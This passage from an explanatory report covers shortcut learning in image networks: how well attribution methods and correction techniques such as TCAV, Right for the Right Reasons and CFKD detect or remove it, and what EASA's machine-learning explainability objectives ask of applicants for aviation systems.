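| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation matches the tag best when the network uses the tag. On the hand X-rays, it also matches best when the network ignores the tag, as expected of a method that behaves like an edge detector. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matches the tag better for the network that ignores it. Part of the similarity may come from the blank areas that both maps share, but the comparison still suggests that, in taxiing, a map that highlights a side stripe is weak evidence that the network uses the stripe.

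A person who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On such images, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 between the maps of spurious and normal networks. These values mean weak similarity on the scale Adebayo and colleagues use, so the maps did differ, although Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem. The difference would help only someone who had a normal network to compare with and knew how much the maps of two normal networks usually differ.

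None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the planted background blur, even to someone who knew to look for it. A blur has no compact shape for an attribution map to highlight. Haze over a runway might be similarly hard to find.

The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. With TCAV, the user chooses a concept and supplies images with and without it. The method finds the direction in the network's activations that separates the two sets, then measures how the output changes along that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and raised fewer false alarms than the maps. It did not detect the blur, and scores for legitimate concepts such as "wrist" did not reveal that the network was using a tag. The other method ranks training images by their influence on one test result. It can find other tagged images, but only if the user starts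 from a tagged one.

### What people concluded from the explanations

In the same study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible false cues.

When people saw only the spurious classifier's predictions, the median rating was 4 both among those who knew about the possible cues and among those who didn't. Any of the three explanations lowered the uninformed group's median to 3, a rating that indicates doubt but not rejection. The median fell to 2 only among people who knew about the possible cues and used TCAV.

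The explanations may have helped the uninformed group slightly. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, its members rated the normal classifier 4 and the spurious one 3. With the ranking of training images, they rated both 3, so that explanation seems to have made them more cautious without helping them tell the two apart.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal cues the user doesn't know about, and proposes a common way to compare different kinds of explanation in that situation. This comparison tests how much information the explanations contain, but a person reading them may still not notice it.

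A cue can also be too rare in the training data to find by chance. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), one to three training images with a planted pattern were enough to make networks noticeably more inclined towards the pattern's class. Someone looking through a few hundred attribution maps would probably never see one of those images.

### Where networks keep a false cue

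Another approach is to look for the cue inside the network. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces the neuron spurious score, which uses explanation methods to measure how much one internal unit depends on a false cue. The paper covers convolutional networks and vision transformers. A network's accuracy on the group of images it classifies worst can rise while these scores barely change. The later layers may give less weight to units that still respond to the cue, so a high score for a unit doesn't show how much the cue affects the output.

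*NeuronTune* (2025) looks for suspect units without a marked cue. For each class and unit, it calculates

δ = median activation on misclassified images − median activation on correctly classified images

If a unit's median is 2.1 on the errors and 0.4 on the correct images, δ is 1.7, and the positive value suggests that the unit contributes to the errors. Calculating δ requires images on which the cue has already caused the network to make errors. A taxiing network might make no such errors if the same shadow pattern appeared in every training and test image.

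Researchers disagree about how concentrated these cues are within a network. *Uncovering memorization effect in the presence of spurious correlations* finds them in a small set of units. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds shortcut learning spread through the whole network. It reports that early layers mostly encode the cue, while late layers mostly lose the valid features. Both papers could be right, since the small set could include a few units from each layer. If late layers do lose valid features, deleting a shortcut near the output might leave the network with few valid features to use instead.

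### Penalising the use of marked inputs

Once someone has identified an irrelevant part of the image, they can try to train the network not to use it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the training error:

L = −Σ log(probability of the right answer) + λ₁ × Σ (A × ∂S/∂x)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

A is 1 for each input that a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. S is the sum of the predicted log probabilities for all classes, and ∂S/∂x is its gradient with respect to one input. The middle term therefore grows when a small change in a marked input would alter the predictions. The last term keeps the weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

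For a taxiing network, the penalty could apply to the gradient of the estimated offset instead. Suppose the estimate is a × v + b × s, where v is the offset measured from the painted line and s is the offset suggested by a shadow. If both are exactly right in every training image, any a and b that add up to 1 give zero error. The gradient with respect to s is b, so marking s as irrelevant adds λ₁ × b² to the loss. The total loss is then lowest at a = 1 and b = 0, where the estimate depends only on the painted line.

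Ross and colleagues showed this kind of switch on tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules. Without the penalty, the network always learned the rule about the four corner pixels. It learned the other rule when the corners were marked in about 5% of the training images. Fifty marked images (0.2%) were enough if every training step included some of them. At intermediate settings, the network mixed the two rules.

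They also added a grey patch to a corner of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. The unpenalised network got 99.6% right in training but 55% in the test, compared with 96% in a test on digits without patches. The researchers report that the penalty solved the problem. Testing with random patches provides good evidence because it checks the network's answers and doesn't rely on a map.

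### A clean map with the reliance still there

The penalty acts on the gradient, which describes only very small changes around the training images. A network could satisfy it and still respond to a large change. Suppose a marked spot has brightness 0.2 when it is bare tarmac and 0.9 when it is painted, and the network adds this to its offset estimate:

6 × [5 × max(0, s − 0.4) − 5 × max(0, s − 0.6)] metres

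At a brightness of 0.2, both terms are zero. At 0.9, the bracket is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, so the paint shifts the estimate by 6 m. But the function rises only between 0.4 and 0.6, so it is flat at 0.2 and 0.9. The gradient is therefore zero in every training image, so the penalty is also zero and a gradient map shows nothing at the spot.

A map can also look clean because the network is very certain. Ross and colleagues note that gradients can be too small to be informative far from the boundary between two classes. Suppose a two-class network is 99% certain, and its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) rise by 3 per unit of a marked input. The gradient of the probability is 0.99 × 0.01 × 3, or about 0.03. The gradient of S is −2.94, so the penalty as they define it can still have an effect where a map of probabilities would look almost blank. The penalty doesn't help with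 the flat function above.

The mark may also miss part of the cue. Someone who marks the shadow beside the runway may leave out the strip where it crosses the centreline, because the network needs those pixels to detect the paint. The network could then use the shadow there. If gradients miss the cue from the start, shrinking them may not stop the network from using it. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 result that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks do not indicate which features the networks rely on.

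### Five ways to correct a shortcut, compared

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, and its other names, compared correction methods under deliberately hard conditions. They used five image collections:

- Squares: classify a small square as dark or bright; the cue is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: classify a face as smiling or not; the cue is how opaque a watermark is.
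- Blond: classify hair as blond or not; the cue is the person's gender.
- Camelyon17: classify tissue as cancerous or healthy; the cue is the colour tint of each hospital's images.
- Follicles: classify the growth stage of ovarian follicles; the cue is their size, which went with the stage in the original data.

For the first four, they built a symmetric version, in which the cue indicated the correct class in 98% of images, and an asymmetric version, in which the cue was unevenly distributed in only one class. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images. The rarest combination of class and cue had eight training images and two validation images.

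The uncorrected network for symmetric Squares scored 97.5% on validation images, which had the same bias as the training data. On a balanced test it scored 51.1%, about the same as guessing, and it got 1.8% right in its worst group.

The five corrections work as follows:

- DFR retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with large errors.
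- P-ClArC finds the cue's direction in the activations and removes it from every image's activations.
- RR-ClArC penalises the output's sensitivity to that direction, much as Ross and colleagues penalise sensitivity to marked pixels.
- CFKD alters images until the network changes its answer. If a teacher says that the true class has not changed, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

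All the methods except CFKD need labels marking which images contain the cue. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the groups, when the researchers supplied the true labels.

| Data | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
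| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

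CFKD came first in six of the nine rows. But its worst-group accuracy was only 51.2% on symmetric Smiling, and on asymmetric Camelyon17 it lowered that accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not work out why it failed on asymmetric Camelyon17.

The comparison probably makes CFKD look better than it is. CFKD's teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the bias, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. DFR had to reuse training images that the network had usually memorised, so it had little to learn from. Both researchers have also written papers on CFKD.

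### Finding the cue was harder than correcting it

In practice, the cue labels are not available, so Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps and had exposed the aeroplane classifier's use of padding. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine data sets. The labels were almost perfect for Squares, but only 20% were right in one small group of symmetric Smiling. For Blond, SpRAy gave no usable labels.

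Even the successes relied on a person who already knew the planted cue. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers tried many settings and then drew the clusters by hand on plots of the data. They doubt that someone who did not know the cue could have done the same.

SpRAy sometimes grouped images by something other than the planted cue, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background colour behind blond people. The study counts these groupings as failures. But the bar appeared in only one class of tissue images, so the network may have used it, and an engineer looking for unknown shortcuts would want to know about it.

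Wrong labels could make a correction harmful. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on Follicles, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. The settings were also hard to choose, because a rare group with two validation images can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. On asymmetric Blond, this led the researchers to apply P-ClArC at a layer that was not the best on the test images.

### What a runway version would look like

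None of the aviation studies described so far trained a network on a planted false cue. The public runway images used for the landing network would suit such a test. An experimenter could add a faint grey patch below the runway and line it up with the runway's centre in 98% of the training images. A second set of images could have a shadow band across the runway, and a third a slight blur whose strength varies with the distance to the runway. The experimenter would also train control networks on images with the same patches, shadows and blur applied at random, so that the cues are useless.

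The experimenter would then confirm the reliance by moving the patch. If moving it 50 pixels shifts the predicted corners by 45 pixels in a planted network and by 2 in a control, the experimenter knows which network relies on the patch. Testers who know nothing about the cues would receive the networks in random order, and each would apply one method: attribution maps, VeriX, atoms or a search over simulated scenes. Suppose there are ten planted networks and ten controls, and a method flags eight of the planted ones and one control. Nine networks picked at random would include at least eight planted ones only about 0.3% of the time.

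The planted patch would be a particularly direct test of the sorting of atoms. If the patch appears equally often in all four image sources, the reliance score should miss reliance on it, just as it would miss reliance on a clear sky.

A small version of this test can be run on the existing landing network. The coloured square in the corner of its images indicates which of several parallel runways to locate, so changing the square from red to blue should move the predicted runway corners from the left runway to the right one. If it does, an explanation method that gives the square no importance in those images has missed a cue the network uses.

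## What European guidance asks an applicant to show

A company that wants to fly a learned controller on a European airliner has to persuade EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. In March 2024, EASA set out the evidence it expects in Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning. The paper is not binding, and EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. But EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which is specific to one certification project, so applicants have good reason to follow it. Its use cases include Daedalean's visual landing system and Boeing's automatic taxiing system.

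### From concept paper to proposed rules

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 the system informs or advises, and a person decides and acts. At Level 2 it can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 it has full authority, with at most remote monitoring. A network that shows the crew their position on approach would probably be Level 1, and one that steers the aircraft along a taxiway while the pilot watches would probably be Level 2.

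EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. A second proposal is meant to fit these general specifications into the rules for each field of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as its expected date. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to issue its responses or the second proposal.

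EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. EASA does not seem to have published a final version, since its consultation page still listed it as "Proposed Issue 3" on 5 December.

| | Issue 02 | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2024 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| Status | Concept paper, not binding | Proposed rules | Draft concept paper |
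| Kinds of AI | Supervised and some unsupervised learning | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| Levels | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Adds 3 |

The reinforcement-learned Citation controllers therefore fall outside Issue 02. Issue 03 would bring their training method into scope, but one of them keeps adjusting its weights in flight, and EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposed rules don't permit learning during operation. Developers would have to retrain offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change process.

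EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. Aviation engineers assign each software or hardware item a development assurance level, from A for items whose failure could be catastrophic to E for items with no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept supervised learning on aircraft only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. In conventional systems, an item can sometimes get a lower level because an independent item backs it up, but Issue 02 rules out such reductions for items inside a learned component. For now, EASA would refuse a landing network whose undetected error could crash the aircraft, however well its developers could explain it.

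### Learning assurance and the shadow problem

Most of the technical objectives in Issue 02 belong to learning assurance. EASA defines this as the planned, systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises well enough and is robust. The work follows a "W-shaped" process. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training.

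As Christensen and colleagues summarise the objectives, applicants need measurable generalisation bounds, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that behaviour is stable across the whole operational design domain, including edge cases. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do in operation than in testing. One simple version, Hoeffding's inequality, states that with probability 1 − δ

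error in operation ≤ error in the test + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of test images. Take the shadow-reading network from the earlier worked example, which was wrong on 2% of held-out images. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.012, so the bound is 3.2%. At a new airport the same network is wrong half the time. The bound is still mathematically correct, because it assumes that the images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images.

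EASA's data objectives are meant to ensure that assumption holds. The data have to be complete and representative of the operational design domain, so if the domain includes other airports, the data should too. This would protect against the shadow cue if the crews at those airports drove at mixed times of day. But an applicant who checks each condition separately could still miss the problem. Suppose a set of 1,000 images has 490 left-hand images from the morning, 490 right-hand images from the afternoon, and 10 of each of the other two combinations. Half are from the morning and half are left-hand, so each condition looks balanced, but the shadows still give the right answer 98% of the time.

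### What explanations are for

EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough. It therefore adds 19 explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19. The first nine concern engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and the other ten concern the system's users.

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than the end users who needs explanations. Under EXP-02, the applicant describes what each of them needs. EASA's anticipated means of compliance, its suggestion for how to meet the objective, adds that these needs should at least support three goals:

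- strengthening the link between input and output
- detecting residual bias in the trained model or in the version that runs on the aircraft
- the absence of unintended behaviours.

All three are relevant to shortcuts. For the taxiing network, an engineer might strengthen the input-output link by showing that the estimate follows the centreline when the centreline moves. Reliance on shadows might count as residual bias, and steering towards a side stripe is certainly unintended. Elsewhere in the paper, EASA also says that one reason developers need explanations is to establish causal relationships between a model's input and output.

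The obligation is weaker than these aims. The applicant "should" characterise a need, and explanations have to support the absence of unintended behaviours but need not establish it. Under EXP-03, the applicant then identifies and documents methods of its own choosing that satisfy the stated needs.

For examples of methods, EASA refers to *CoDANN II* (2021), a report it wrote with Daedalean. Some of these methods explain the network as a whole, for example by showing what its filters respond to or which inputs activate a unit most strongly. Others explain a single output, for example with saliency maps, displays of activations, or simple models that imitate the network near one input. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects it to change with research. Werner (2026) similarly writes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that no regulatory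 guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting the objectives on defining a learned component's operational design domain.

An authority could read EXP-03 leniently or strictly. On the lenient reading, an applicant could submit saliency maps that highlight the centreline, although such maps can highlight a cue that the network ignores. On the strict reading, a method has to satisfy the needs stated under EXP-02, so the authority could reject maps that can't show whether the output depends on the highlighted pixels. The text supports the strict reading reasonably well, but it gives authorities no test for whether a method satisfies those needs.

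### Confidence, monitoring and recording

The next six objectives concern the system in service. EASA asks the applicant to design it so that it can:

- indicate how confident it is in its output, from measurements or a calculated uncertainty (EXP-04)
- monitor whether its inputs are inside the operational design domain, in both range and distribution (EXP-05)
- monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits (EXP-06)
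- monitor whether its confidence stays at the specified level (EXP-07).

EXP-08 includes the results of this monitoring in the data to record. Under EXP-09, the applicant provides the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

A system could do all of this and still rely on a shortcut. On a sunny afternoon at an airport inside the domain, the network that relies on shadows would receive permitted inputs and give plausible, confident outputs. None of the three monitoring objectives mentions the network's internal features, which Valentin and colleagues' runtime monitor examines.

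For accident investigation, EASA suggests storing enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, in crashworthy memory if the system is airborne. It doesn't suggest storing activations, but a network with frozen weights will produce the same activations again from the same image. Investigators could therefore rerun the network, cover a stripe or remove an atom, and see whether the output changes.

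But they would need the images. One colour image of 360 by 200 pixels takes up 216,000 bytes, so ten minutes of taxiing at 25 images a second would take up about 3.2 GB uncompressed. Compression would reduce this, but if it discards detail, the rerun may not match what happened on the aircraft.

### Explanations for the crew

Under the objectives for end users, explanations should be clear (EXP-11), relevant (EXP-12), suitably detailed (EXP-13) and well timed (EXP-15). EASA considers an explanation relevant if the person receiving it can use it to judge whether a decision is appropriate. The explanation might describe the goal, the data sources, the reasoning steps or the weight given to each factor.

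A cockpit crew with little time can't absorb a long explanation. EASA also suggests that someone who already trusts the system might accept a shorter one. That would limit workload, but the crew would then get the least information about a system that had gained their trust by relying on a shortcut.

EXP-17 comes closest to requiring that an explanation be true. The applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the task. EASA doesn't define validity here and gives no anticipated means of compliance for EXP-17. The requirement is demanding if a valid explanation must correctly identify what the output depended on. If the explanation only has to look consistent with the output, a persuasive but wrong map might pass.

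### Whether "situation representation" means activations

Valentin and colleagues link their work on the landing network to two other objectives. Under HF-01, the applicant should design the system so that it can build "its own individual situation representation". Under HF-03, the system should support situation awareness shared with the end user. They treat the network's activations as the situation representation. On that reading, finding runway features among the activations helps to show compliance.

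EASA describes a situation representation as the machine equivalent of situation awareness and doesn't say how a system should store it. When a network goes straight from pixels to corner positions, only its activations could contain a representation of the runway. EASA also wants learning assurance to open the "black box" as far as practicable, and examining activations is one way to do this.

The surrounding text makes this reading hard to defend. Both objectives are in the section on human-AI teaming, and a note there applies the section's objectives to Level 2B, in which a person and a system pursue a common goal, communicate and reallocate tasks as they go. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot, whereas a network that locates four runway corners does not work with a person in any of these ways.

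EASA's definition also covers the end user's state and the aim of projecting the situation into the near future. The landing network processes one image at a time, receives no information about the pilot and does not forecast what will happen next. EASA's discussion of how to comply with HF-01 covers access to enough aircraft parameters for long enough, and enough computing power to process them. Under HF-03, the system should be able to modify its situation awareness at the end user's request. A pilot could sensibly correct a displayed list of nearby traffic but could hardly correct a vector of 384 numbers.

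Even if the reading were right, HF-01 would require only that the system can build a representation. A network could represent the runway perfectly and still base its output on something else. EXP-02 and EXP-03 seem to fit this research better, because they deal with residual bias and unintended behaviour and list displays of activations among the methods. Linking the research to them instead would not weaken the technical results.

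### How the newer texts treat explanation

EASA told Halldale that NPA 2025-07 addresses unintended behaviour, transparency, uncertain outcomes, changes in performance over time and data from outside the intended domain. Issue 02 covers largely the same concerns. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, 120magl's summary for drone operators, groups operational explainability and shared situational awareness under human-centred design. If the summary is accurate, the proposed rules also treat shared awareness as a relation between people and the system, which is further evidence against equating it with activations.

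According to 120magl, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, so the limit on criticality remains in some form. In the article's own example, which doesn't come from an EASA decision, automated taxiing might fall into the middle of five hazard classes and need rigorous testing and fallback procedures.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA still separates explanations for developers from those for users. EASA also accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. It describes the operational design domain as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. From this proxy, a reviewer learns only that an output occurred in declared conditions. At the training airports, that would be equally true of a network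 that follows shadows.

mefby also describes a new idea that cuts the other way on criticality. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A learned controller might then need less evidence about its behaviour because of its good results. This is defensible if the benefit comes from operation across the whole domain. If it comes from a few airports, a shortcut that works there could help the controller earn the concession.

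### The industry standard and the FAA

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the details, as they do with DO-178C for conventional software. The equivalent for machine learning is ED-324/ARP6983, which a joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE has been preparing. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee told a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting that it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. A first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments.

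The standard missed that date. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found it still in draft on 2 October, and EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

As presented in 2025, the first issue covers only supervised learning that stops before deployment, at level C or below on aircraft. It leaves out human factors, so explanations for the crew are outside its scope. SAE International and EUROCAE state that people can't directly understand the design of a machine learning model or trace it to functional needs. They therefore specify performance, data quality and process, and treat safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This approach offers little protection against a misleading cue present in both the training and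 test data.

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. In it, the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service, and favours introducing AI step by step. Christensen and colleagues group the roadmap with EASA's concept paper as initial guidance on future certification, so it isn't binding either.

### Supporting evidence rather than proof

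None of these texts, as published or described, requires an applicant to prove that a controller's outputs rest on valid grounds. Issue 02 asks for supporting evidence, and EASA plans for cases where that evidence is insufficient. One of the four building blocks of its framework, safety risk mitigation, exists because developers may not always be able to examine a system's inner workings well enough to meet every objective. The remaining risk then has to be handled in other ways.

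EASA (2026) took a similar approach in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It suggested questions for them to ask applicants about the intended function, the data, generalisation, robustness, the human role and monitoring in service. The paper covers explanations under the human role. None of the questions is about which features of the scene the output depends on.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more than this. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decision-making, and that calling a system "AI" doesn't justify understanding it less. Applied strictly, this standard would probably exclude every image-based network described so far.

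EASA's position is easier to defend at present, because no available method can prove that a camera-based network decides on valid grounds across its whole domain. Requiring such proof would amount to a ban. But leaving the choice of method to the applicant is a weakness. EASA could require more without demanding proof. For example, applicants could have to show that their chosen method detects a false cue planted in a copy of the network, or report what happens to the output when suspect features change.

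### What EASA has approved

There is little public record of anyone applying these objectives to a finished product. In its September paper, EASA describes AI in initial airworthiness as "being explored", mainly to assist crews, and names no approved learned function. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual traffic detection, visual landing and runway incursion detection among the aviation use cases, but also names no approval. A minor function could have been approved without appearing in either document. None of the learned controllers in the earlier sections is approved for service, and the ACAS X systems that regulators have accepted use tables instead of neural networks.

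Most cockpit products now on show advise the crew. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, an EASA competition finalist that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker says that the pilot still makes the decisions and that the crew can trace the software's reasoning.

Approval may take much longer for controllers that act on their own. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. If his secondhand account is right, a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway under a pilot's supervision is still about nine years from approval.
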